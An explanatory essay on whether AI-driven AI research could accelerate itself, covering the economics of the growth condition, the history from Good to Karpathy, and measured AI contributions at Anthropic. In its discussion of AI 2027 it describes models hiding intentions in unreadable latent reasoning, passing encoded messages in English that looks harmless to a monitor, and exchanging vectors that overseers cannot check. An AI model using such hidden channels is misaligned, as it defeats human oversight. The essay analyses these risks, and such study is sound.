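# Whether AI progress can feed on itself when the work stops being readable by people

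## The argument, its terms and where it comes from

AI companies now use their own systems to write code, launch experiments and summarise results as part of building the next ones. If better systems are also better at building their successors, progress might speed up without more staff or computers, a possibility people have discussed since the 1960s. Most of what AI systems contribute today is recorded in English or ordinary program code, which a patient person can follow. A newer version of the idea is that if systems come to reason, exchange messages and design their successors in forms no person can read, people could lose their role in the work, and progress could then accelerate unchecked.

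Whether AI speeds up AI research is a separate question from whether unreadable work is what makes the difference. A company could get an enormous speed-up from AI that writes clear code, and a model could reason in a form nobody can read without performing any better. So even strong evidence that AI research has sped up neither supports nor weakens the claim about readability.

### Language models and how people build them

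A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary may hold about 100,000 of them. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and then transforms the vectors arithmetically in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. It uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every input.

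A model's weights come from training rather than being written by hand. Training starts with random weights and a very large amount of text. A program has the model predict the next token, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and it does this an enormous number of times. The finished model works, often very well, but training doesn't record what each weight is for. The field of interpretability exists because of this, and tries to work out how finished models function.

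Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This chain of thought is made of ordinary tokens, so a person can read it and learn something about how the model reached its answer, though the written steps can mislead. Latent reasoning, which some authors call "neuralese", carries out intermediate steps in vectors instead of written tokens.

AI research is a cycle. Researchers think of a change, such as a new kind of layer or a better mix of training text, write it as code and run small experiments to see whether it helps. Changes that help go into a large training run, and researchers test the resulting model to decide what to try next. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source project by an OpenAI co-founder, runs the whole cycle in miniature on a single graphics processor. An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a code editor,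 does the research. It edits one file of Python code, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks how well that model predicts text outside its training set. It then keeps or discards the edit and repeats the process, about twelve times an hour. A person writes the agent's instructions in a plain text file, leaves the agent running overnight and has a log of roughly a hundred experiments by morning.

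### Five premises

Premise by premise, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems contribute to AI research, and better systems contribute more.
2. A growing share of that contribution takes forms that people cannot read.
3. Those forms are more productive than readable ones.
4. People can then follow a change only by reverse-engineering it (working out how it functions with no description of its design), and this takes longer than making the change.
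5. People therefore either slow the research down or drop out of it, and if they drop out, growth feeds on itself.

The list is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom sets out all five parts together. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closest to a full statement.

If better AI makes AI research more productive, and that research yields better AI, the two form a feedback loop. This follows from the opening premise alone, without any assumption about readability. The loop speeds up on its own only if further improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. That condition has a precise mathematical form, which is the same for readable and unreadable work.

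The productivity claim explains why a company would give up readable work, even though such work is easier to debug and supervise. *AI 2027* estimates that a model that passes vectors back to itself could carry more than 1,000 times as much information per step as one that has to reduce each step to a token. More information per step need not mean better research. If the gain turns out to be small, the share of unreadable work might still grow, but only through accident or neglect, and a company could reverse it with little loss.

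The word "follow" in the fourth premise can mean knowing why a change works or knowing only that it works. In *autoresearch*, the agent keeps an edit because one number went down, and nobody has to understand why. Plenty of AI research by humans has worked the same way. A trick lowers the error, everybody adopts it, and an explanation comes years later or never. If testing is enough, people can stay in charge of the research without reverse-engineering a single change, and the argument fails at this premise. The reply is that a test catches only what it measures. A change can raise the score on every test in use and still damage something that nobody thought to test, and a person who understood the change might have foreseen the damage. The strength of the argument depends heavily on how much understanding, beyond test results, AI research needs to keep progressing.

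The last premise assumes that growth will feed on itself once people drop out. That is true only if their reading was what held growth back, but research also waits for computing power and for experiments to finish. In *AI 2027*, which forecasts very fast progress, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model that together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times human speed. The company's algorithmic progress rises only fourfold, which *AI 2027* attributes to bottlenecks and diminishing returns on programming labour.

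Research may also get worse without people. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. He points out that today's agents are many copies of the same training, and that a loop needs varied input to amplify anything other than noise. His argument would apply equally to copies that wrote everything down in clear English. If he is right, though, removing people takes away one source of variety, and the fifth premise is wrong that progress accelerates at that point.

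### Where readability can go missing

"Unreadable work" covers at least four different things, and they do not have to go together.

A model's reasoning is the case that gets the most attention. Vectors may replace the chain of thought, but it can also become unreadable while still made of tokens. *AI 2027* mentions that training might produce artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to interpret, or English that looks harmless to a monitor but that the models use to pass on something else.

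Messages between agents are a separate matter from reasoning, because a model could reason in English and still send its results to another model as vectors. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats this as a pivotal step in the scenario because researchers cannot check what the systems send each other once the messages are vectors. The scenario's agents also keep their long-term memory as bundles of vectors, and some of these memory banks serve every agent in a company.

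Unreadable code and designs are more familiar. Every program ends up as a binary, the raw instructions that a processor executes, and hardly anybody can read one. This does little harm as long as people can read the source code instead. It would be a problem if a binary never had source code, or if machines had revised the source so often that it no longer helped anyone understand the program. A model's design can become just as hard to understand, because an automatic search may find an arrangement of layers that works well but that no person or machine ever had a reason for choosing.

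Weights differ from the rest because they have always been unreadable. People designed and trained the early language models without help from AI, even though they could not read the models' weights. *AI 2027* assumes that this will not change much by 2027: its safety team identifies a few of the circuits that a model with trillions of weights uses to retrieve facts. People have still advanced AI research quickly, so unreadable weights alone cannot be enough to push them out of the field. A machine that edited weights directly, following its own plan, would be new, because until now training has set them.

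All four should be distinguished from work that people could read but haven't. *autoresearch* can run a hundred experiments in a night, each of which leaves behind an edit to one file of ordinary Python. A researcher who looks only at the final score has left the edits unread, but she could still go back and follow every one. By contrast, if one step of a model's reasoning passes a vector of several thousand numbers to the next, she can't learn what the numbers stand for just by looking at them. The vector is unreadable until somebody finds a method for decoding it.

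Unread work and unreadable work also need different remedies. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what the new model does in one day. If they need three, a single team ends a thirty-day month with sixty days of checking left to do, and the backlog keeps growing. Three teams could keep up, or one team could check a random third of the output. Other machines could also read the work on people's behalf. If the work is unreadable, extra readers don't help until there is a method for decoding it. A good part of what people say about humans losing track of AI research concerns volume and speed, which would be a problem even if every line were in plain English.

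### From Good to Karpathy

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that AI progress can feed on itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

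Good did not discuss whether people could read the machine's work, but he seems to have expected that they could. In an earlier sketch, Good (1962) imagined that people would educate a machine, "teach it its own construction" and then ask it for a larger and more economical design. To do this, they would need a description of its construction. His later paper contains the famous sentence that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Many quotations drop the second half of that sentence, which adds the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control. The longer version appears in an extract on Bookmate from a book by Nick Bostrom. Good worried about whether the machine would be willing to explain itself, but he seems to have assumed that it could do so in terms people would understand.

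Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement", had a more specific mechanism in mind. His post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which appeared on 1 December 2008 according to a LessWrong rerun, is about an AI that rewrites the algorithms it runs on. Suppose such an AI is given the task of inventing a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it finds a method better than its own, it can install that method in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory. People invented farming and science, each of which made further inventions easier, but they did it all with much the same brains. Yudkowsky expected a self-rewriting AI's progress either to fizzle out or to explode, and thought anything like a human pace very unlikely. He gave two examples of fizzling out. A compiler (a program that translates source code into efficient binaries) can recompile itself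 to run faster, but only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, kept going for a few rounds and then stopped improving.

Readability plays almost the opposite role here from the one it plays in the five premises. Yudkowsky's 2008 machine understands what each piece of its code is for and uses that understanding to improve it, so a design it could not read would be an obstacle to takeoff. A present-day language model has no such insight into its own workings. If its developers set it to work on its successor, it faces the same unlabelled weights that they do and proceeds much as they would, by changing the data or the training code and testing the result. The newer argument attributes takeoff to people's inability to read the design, and mostly doesn't address whether the machines can read it.

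The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has spread well beyond Yudkowsky's use of it. The LessWrong wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement*, from a forum that grew up around his writing, defines it as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements, which describes growth but leaves the method open. According to Huang's newsletter on the subject, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses it for an AI that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. Huang's own account is looser still, since the loop may be weak, partial and heavily supervised, and people may still do much of the work. In its loosest sense, the phrase fits any laboratory whose programmers use AI to write training code, so someone could truthfully say that recursive self-improvement has begun even if nothing like what Yudkowsky described exists.

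The term's vagueness can be useful for marketing and fundraising. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects reactions to the term's sudden popularity. One is from Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who said that Anthropic's account mixed some marketing with a lot of sincere belief. A technology analyst observed that the latest very large seed investments had gone to start-ups working on the same trend. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, which is a fair question because it might be a running program, a line of models or a whole company with its staff and data centres.

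*AI 2027* was the first to describe the loop and the loss of readability together in detail. By early 2027 in the story, a company called OpenBrain has thousands of copies of its model Agent-2 working as automated researchers. In March they produce two breakthroughs. One is latent reasoning, together with the vector memory. The other is a training method that lets a model spend far more computation than usual on a problem, keeps the best results, trains a new model to reach them with less computation, and repeats. These breakthroughs lead to Agent-3, the model behind the fourfold speed-up. Researchers who used to read the chain of thought now have to ask the model to translate its thoughts, or try to interpret the vectors with whatever tools they have. Copies of the older Agent-2 take over much of the monitoring.

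AI 2027 therefore contains four of the five premises in some form, and part of the fifth. People are still involved in the research that spring. OpenBrain keeps its engineers because they are better than the models at judging which research is worth doing, a skill that has proved hard to train. The two breakthroughs arrive together, and the scenario doesn't separate how much of the fourfold gain comes from the unreadable reasoning and how much from the training recipe. Its concern with latent reasoning is mainly that it hides bad intentions. AI 2027 allows that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in mostly faithful English. It calls that story "importantly different and more optimistic" because people would notice misaligned goals much more easily, but it doesn't say that progress would be slower.

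AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story, and its authors present it as uncertain. They wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no leading company had put latent reasoning into its best models, and guessed that the gain was still too small to justify the less efficient training. In July of that year, they moved their median date for a superhuman programmer to a year and a half later.

Karpathy opened the README of *autoresearch* with a mock history from the far future, in which swarms of AI agents do all the research. The agents claim to be in the 10,205th generation of the code, but nobody can tell whether that is right because the code has become "a self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension". In *Karpathy's autoresearch*, the blogger okdalto takes the passage seriously and predicts that once systems improve themselves faster than people can think, software will become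 this kind of black box and the human role will shrink to approving results after the fact.

Karpathy's project is a long way from an AI that keeps optimising its own code and training. Fortune (2026) described that fear, but added that his experiment "wasn't quite this", since the agent does not refine its own training set-up. It works on a separate, much smaller model. Karpathy lets the agent edit only one file, partly to keep the diffs, the line-by-line records of its changes, short enough for a person to review.

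## When improvement feeds on itself: the growth condition

If Karpathy's agent ran on the model it was improving, every discovery would make it a better researcher. But each discovery would also use up one of the easier ideas. Progress might keep accelerating or slow almost to a stop, depending on which effect is stronger.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example of the growth condition in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes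 only three papers, the pair finish it in six weeks, and later doublings come faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for a doubling grows less than twofold each time, and slows down if it grows more.

### The condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research and use the letter A for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles. By one rough measure, based on the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

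In Jones's model, the speed at which A rises depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on A itself:

new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β represents how ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Exponents in a formula like this are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. If β is 0.7, a 1 per cent rise in A raises the yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent. Keeping A growing at the same percentage rate would require a 1 per cent rise, so growth slows unless the company keeps hiring. This is the normal case, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates well below 1 for industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

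AI adds another route from A to new improvements. With better algorithms, the same training compute produces a more capable model, and a more capable model does more of the research. To find the strength of this route, one multiplies the elasticities along it. Say that a 1 per cent rise in A raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.6 per cent. The route through AI then contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding this to the 0.3 that A contributes directly gives the total elasticity, E, of 0.6. In general:

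E = direct effect of A on new improvements + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on new improvements)

Acceleration sustains itself if E is greater than 1 while staff, compute and all other outside inputs stay the same.

If the yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^E, then A's growth rate (the yearly improvement divided by A) is proportional to A^(E − 1). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(E − 1). If E is 0.6, that factor is about 0.76, so if the first doubling takes a year, the next three take roughly 16, 21 and 28 months. If E is 1.2, the factor is about 1.15, and the next three doublings take roughly 10, 9 and 8 months. Growth stays exponential, with every doubling taking a year, only if E is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge because nothing keeps E at that value.

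The loop already helps when E is 0.6. Without AI, E would be 0.3 in this example, and each doubling would cut the growth rate to about 0.62 of its previous value. So AI can make research much faster than it would otherwise have been, and the gains can feed back into more research, without producing self-sustaining acceleration. The route through AI would have to contribute 0.9 instead of 0.3 for E to reach 1.2.

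If E stayed above 1 forever, A would reach infinity at a definite date, a little under eight years from the start in the example with 1.2. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality each round of improvement takes time, because somebody or something has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. If a round can never take less than, say, a week, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but A can't reach infinity unless the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the tenth round takes a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth, the time per round is shrinking too slowly, because the total time still grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly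 unlikely that anyone could bring the time per round arbitrarily close to zero, and doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite AI. The condition on E is about whether progress speeds up by itself, not how far it gets before something stops it.

### Why the loop can weaken

E may change from year to year. The weakest point is the link from capability to new improvements, because research depends on more than AI.

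People are a bottleneck if AI can't do some parts of the work. If a fifth of research consists of judgements that only people can make, and AI does everything else instantly, research gets five times faster but no faster than that, however good the AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues mention "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying, as a possible example.

Research also needs chips for experiments. According to an estimate they cite, about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A company with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips can't test them all. How much this matters depends on whether good researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing better experiments. Two of the co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had tried to measure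 this from changes in wages and chip prices, but their results were inconclusive.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run. A very capable model isn't much use if the company can afford only a few copies, and extra copies may not help for long. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while money spent on people kept bringing improvements.

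Data could also limit progress, since some researchers think that most of what is called algorithmic progress has come from better training data. Others disagree, and automated researchers might produce data themselves.

Limited compute for the final training run could also hold back progress, though this problem is less obvious. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help more at large scale than at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm doesn't help until someone trains a large enough model, so a company with a fixed number of chips would run out of improvements it could use, no matter how many its AI discovered. They are not sure this would happen. Researchers may have found large-scale tricks because the industry was moving to larger scale. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for improvements that suit it, as university groups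 already do.

Money can ease several of these bottlenecks. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys chips and data, which make better AI. In the full version of the model, this second feedback loop can push the system over the threshold even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone. But it's slower, because factories and power plants take years to build, so Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their estimates.

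Even if AI progress accelerates past every bottleneck, only some of AI's capabilities may improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The growth condition includes only the narrow ones. AI might keep getting better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as making a program run faster, while hardly improving at running a hospital. The two kinds of capability are connected, and an AI trying to beat a benchmark could discover a much more efficient way of learning that helped with everything, but the condition doesn't guarantee this.

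The same can happen within AI research, because AI helps with some parts of training a model more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in a training run, and AI improves only one of them. Cutting that one's compute tenfold reduces the total to 55 per cent of the original. Another tenfold cut brings it to 50.5 per cent, and no further improvement to that process can bring it below 50. The early gains look like the beginning of an explosion, but they end when the other process accounts for nearly all the remaining compute, unless AI learns to improve that one too. Some components also have their own ceilings. Low-level code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call these bursts of progress growth spurts, and expect them to be very likely, since AI will probably be best at the parts of the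 work that are easiest to check.

### How strong the loop is now

To see where AI stands, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the number of chips available for experiments have also been roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1. This means companies have had to increase their research effort as fast as efficiency was growing to keep progress steady.

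Capability is harder to measure. The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Across the models in Epoch's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If more efficient algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in compute, an extra point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. Research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to meet the growth condition, so each extra point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 per cent.

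Nobody knows how much an extra point actually raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In early 2025 there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, published with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to 9 per cent per point. On these figures, the loop would have to be somewhat less than twice as strong as it is now to meet the growth condition.

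The 9 per cent could easily be too high. It is based on people's own impressions of their productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be exaggerated, and on engineering work, which is only part of research. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, that Anthropic's figures for the amount of code it merges imply more than a twofold gain per researcher. An exactly twofold gain would reduce the 9 per cent to 4 per cent per point.

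It could also be too low for today's models, because an average over 16 points hides any change along the way. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 13 per cent, not far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate is rising. GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers much more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 had.

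The threshold is as uncertain as the 9 per cent. Estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.5-fold at small scale to tenfold when they include every stage of building a model. If it's tenfold and research effort has only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the loop would already be strong enough. If it's 2.5-fold, a figure for the largest models, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. Research effort may also have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting this would lower the return and raise the threshold, but it's impossible to say by how much because no company publishes the fraction of its research budget spent on running AI.

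That fraction would also allow an estimate that doesn't rely on surveys. Companies presumably spend on AI labour in proportion to what it contributes. If so, the productivity gain per ECI point is the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a factor that Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. If the factor is 0.3, half of all research spending would have to go on running AI for the loop to meet the condition. If it is 0.15, even spending the whole budget this way would fall just short. This estimate is a good deal less favourable to an explosion than the survey, although the factor comes from studies of much older models.

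Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science-fiction writer, estimated a much wider gap in a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He agrees that AI already helps its makers and expects it to do AI research on its own one day, but he thinks this research would still face diminishing returns unless someone made a major conceptual breakthrough. He gives little weight to benchmarks and forecasts, and notes that OpenAI's own records show its models reliably completing only research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

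If running AI takes up a tenth of research budgets, the spending method also gives a gap as large as Naam's, because a tenth of 0.15 to 0.3 is 1.5 to 3 per cent per point, compared with 9 from the survey. Both methods use the same condition and the same 15 per cent threshold, so most of the difference between "less than twice" and "5 to 10 times" could come from the share of research budgets spent on running AI, which companies know but have not published. Naam agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop hasn't reached the threshold yet, but plausible inputs could put it on either side.

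### Gains that get lost on the way

All these estimates ask how much research AI makes possible. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the question of how much of it ends up in the next model. An AI may produce a good idea that nobody evaluates, or that the company can't run safely, or that doesn't work when combined with everything else. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one for epidemics:

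reproduction number = share of the gain that survives × potential gain ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. Below 1, its effects die away.

If the potential gain is 1.5 times the rate at which research gets harder, and 60 per cent of that gain survives, the reproduction number is 0.9. If the company gets better at testing and using what its AI produces, so that 70 per cent survives, the number rises to 1.05 and crosses the threshold without any improvement in the model. Burtsev therefore doesn't expect the crossing to coincide with a particular level of intelligence. He also distinguishes the surviving share from autonomy. The share can be high at a company whose staff check everything, if they check it quickly, and low at a fully automatic laboratory, if most of what it produces is useless. So removing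 people strengthens the loop only if they were discarding or delaying more good work than the system that replaces them.

More staff and more chips don't change the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model. They speed up the search for improvements but use up the easy ideas faster by the same factor. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether the loop has crossed the threshold, especially since a loop that has only just crossed it amplifies improvements very gradually. The time it takes to build a successor also limits how fast improvements compound. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of half a year between an improvement and its effect on research, the lead from one improvement would take almost two years to double, even if research were infinitely fast.

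Burtsev illustrates this with simulated histories. He chose the strength of the loop himself because nobody has measured it. Without any help from AI, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and far superior AI 72 years later. A weak loop that never crosses the threshold brings human-level AI forward by nearly three years and far superior AI by 22 years. With the strongest loop he tries, the interval between them shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. Progress then slows because ideas are running out, though a new approach to AI could supply more ideas and start another burst.

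He also considers several companies at once. Two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and gain another 0.4 from each other through published papers, shared tools or people changing jobs. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent comes from engineers at a single company, so it could understate the strength of the loop across the industry.

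### The case for a threshold within reach

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI did all AI research, with the amount of hardware fixed. In Jones's formula, L is a number of people, and it doesn't grow just because algorithms get better. If AI does all the work, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The exponent of A then rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β. With the β of 0.7 from the earlier example and a λ of 0.9, full automation raises E to 1.2, from 0.6 when AI was only helping.

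The growth condition therefore depends on λ divided by β, which is the return to research. Forethought measures this as the number of times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of the total research put into it. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements that these figures miss, such as better ways of using a finished model and abilities that earlier models lacked. Their best guess after these adjustments is 1 to 4, and most of that range is above the threshold.

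However, the figures come from years when researchers had more chips each year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. In that range, progress could either accelerate explosively or fizzle out.

The need for experiments shows why the question is so hard to settle. The example that gave an E of 1.2 assumed that research needed only labour. Now suppose that half the research effort consists of running experiments, and that a fixed supply of chips fixes their number. Doubling the AI researchers then counts for only half as much, and E drops from 1.2 to 0.75. Eth and Davidson reply that the number of experiments isn't fixed, because better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. If the number of experiments grows as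 fast as the number of researchers, E goes back up to 1.2. Whether it does depends on whether researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments of the same size or have to test their ideas on ever larger models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can teach researchers a lot about large models. But the evidence that many improvements work best at large scale suggests that small experiments will miss some of them.

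Training time could also slow progress, because a large model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of three to finish training sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a bigger model.

Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 1 for the return to research is well inside Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, so the two groups don't disagree much about how quickly ideas get harder to find. They seem to conflict mostly because they look at different stages of automation. The gain of 9 per cent per ECI point is for engineers who use AI for part of their work, and it is too small to meet the growth condition. The Forethought calculation is for a company where AI does everything. With a return of exactly 1 and no shortage of experiments, that company would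 be right at the threshold for an explosion. A slightly higher return would lead to one, while a slightly lower return or a shortage of experiments would prevent it. Naam would still disagree, since he expects full automation to bring diminishing returns. But a weak loop today doesn't tell us much about who is right, because the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a large explosion. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. They call their model "extremely basic" in the paper's Effective Altruism Forum version and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

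Progress could still be fast below the threshold. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which the return to research is only 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows from the start. Even so, the first five doublings take only about ten months and improve AI software roughly thirtyfold.

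## Which parts of AI research machines already do

Machines have taken over some AI research tasks far more than others. AI is strongest at writing code and running experiments, and weakest at choosing what to try and judging the results.

### Writing and reviewing code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the most detailed figures any company had published on the use of AI in its own research. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase that May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure covers only lines merged for production, and it leaves out some of Claude's work because the company can't always trace who wrote a line.

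The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025.) Output per engineer had stayed flat for four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude started working alone for hours at a time.

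An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't done eight times as much work, and Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Long-winded code inflates the line count, and writing code is only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends 40 per cent of her week writing code and the rest planning, reviewing and waiting for results. If she now writes code eight times as fast, the same work takes 65 per cent of a week, so she gets about 1.5 times as much done.

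Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that nobody would have started without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would be unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they didn't save four years of research.

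The two headline figures don't fit together very well either. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Yet one employee quoted in the article hadn't written any code for about five months. Part of the remainder is probably Claude's work that the company failed to attribute, and part is code generated by ordinary software tools.

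Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their own output, about half the increase in lines of code. This estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues used, comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees about how much more they produced on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic, too, expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

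Claude also repairs code and looks for faults. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and it tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff give to Claude Code, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude decides whether a session counts as a success.

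Code review is partly automated too. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it goes in. When Anthropic ran it on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. People still review code, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

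As Anthropic points out, the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a score of 52 doesn't mean that the company can train its real models 52 times as fast. If the starting code had been ten times as fast, the same final program would have scored 5.2. Comparing the models with each other is safer, because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is also informative, but it covers a single working day, so we can't tell from it where a good engineer would get stuck after a month.

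The same approach works on longer projects if success can be reduced to a number. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

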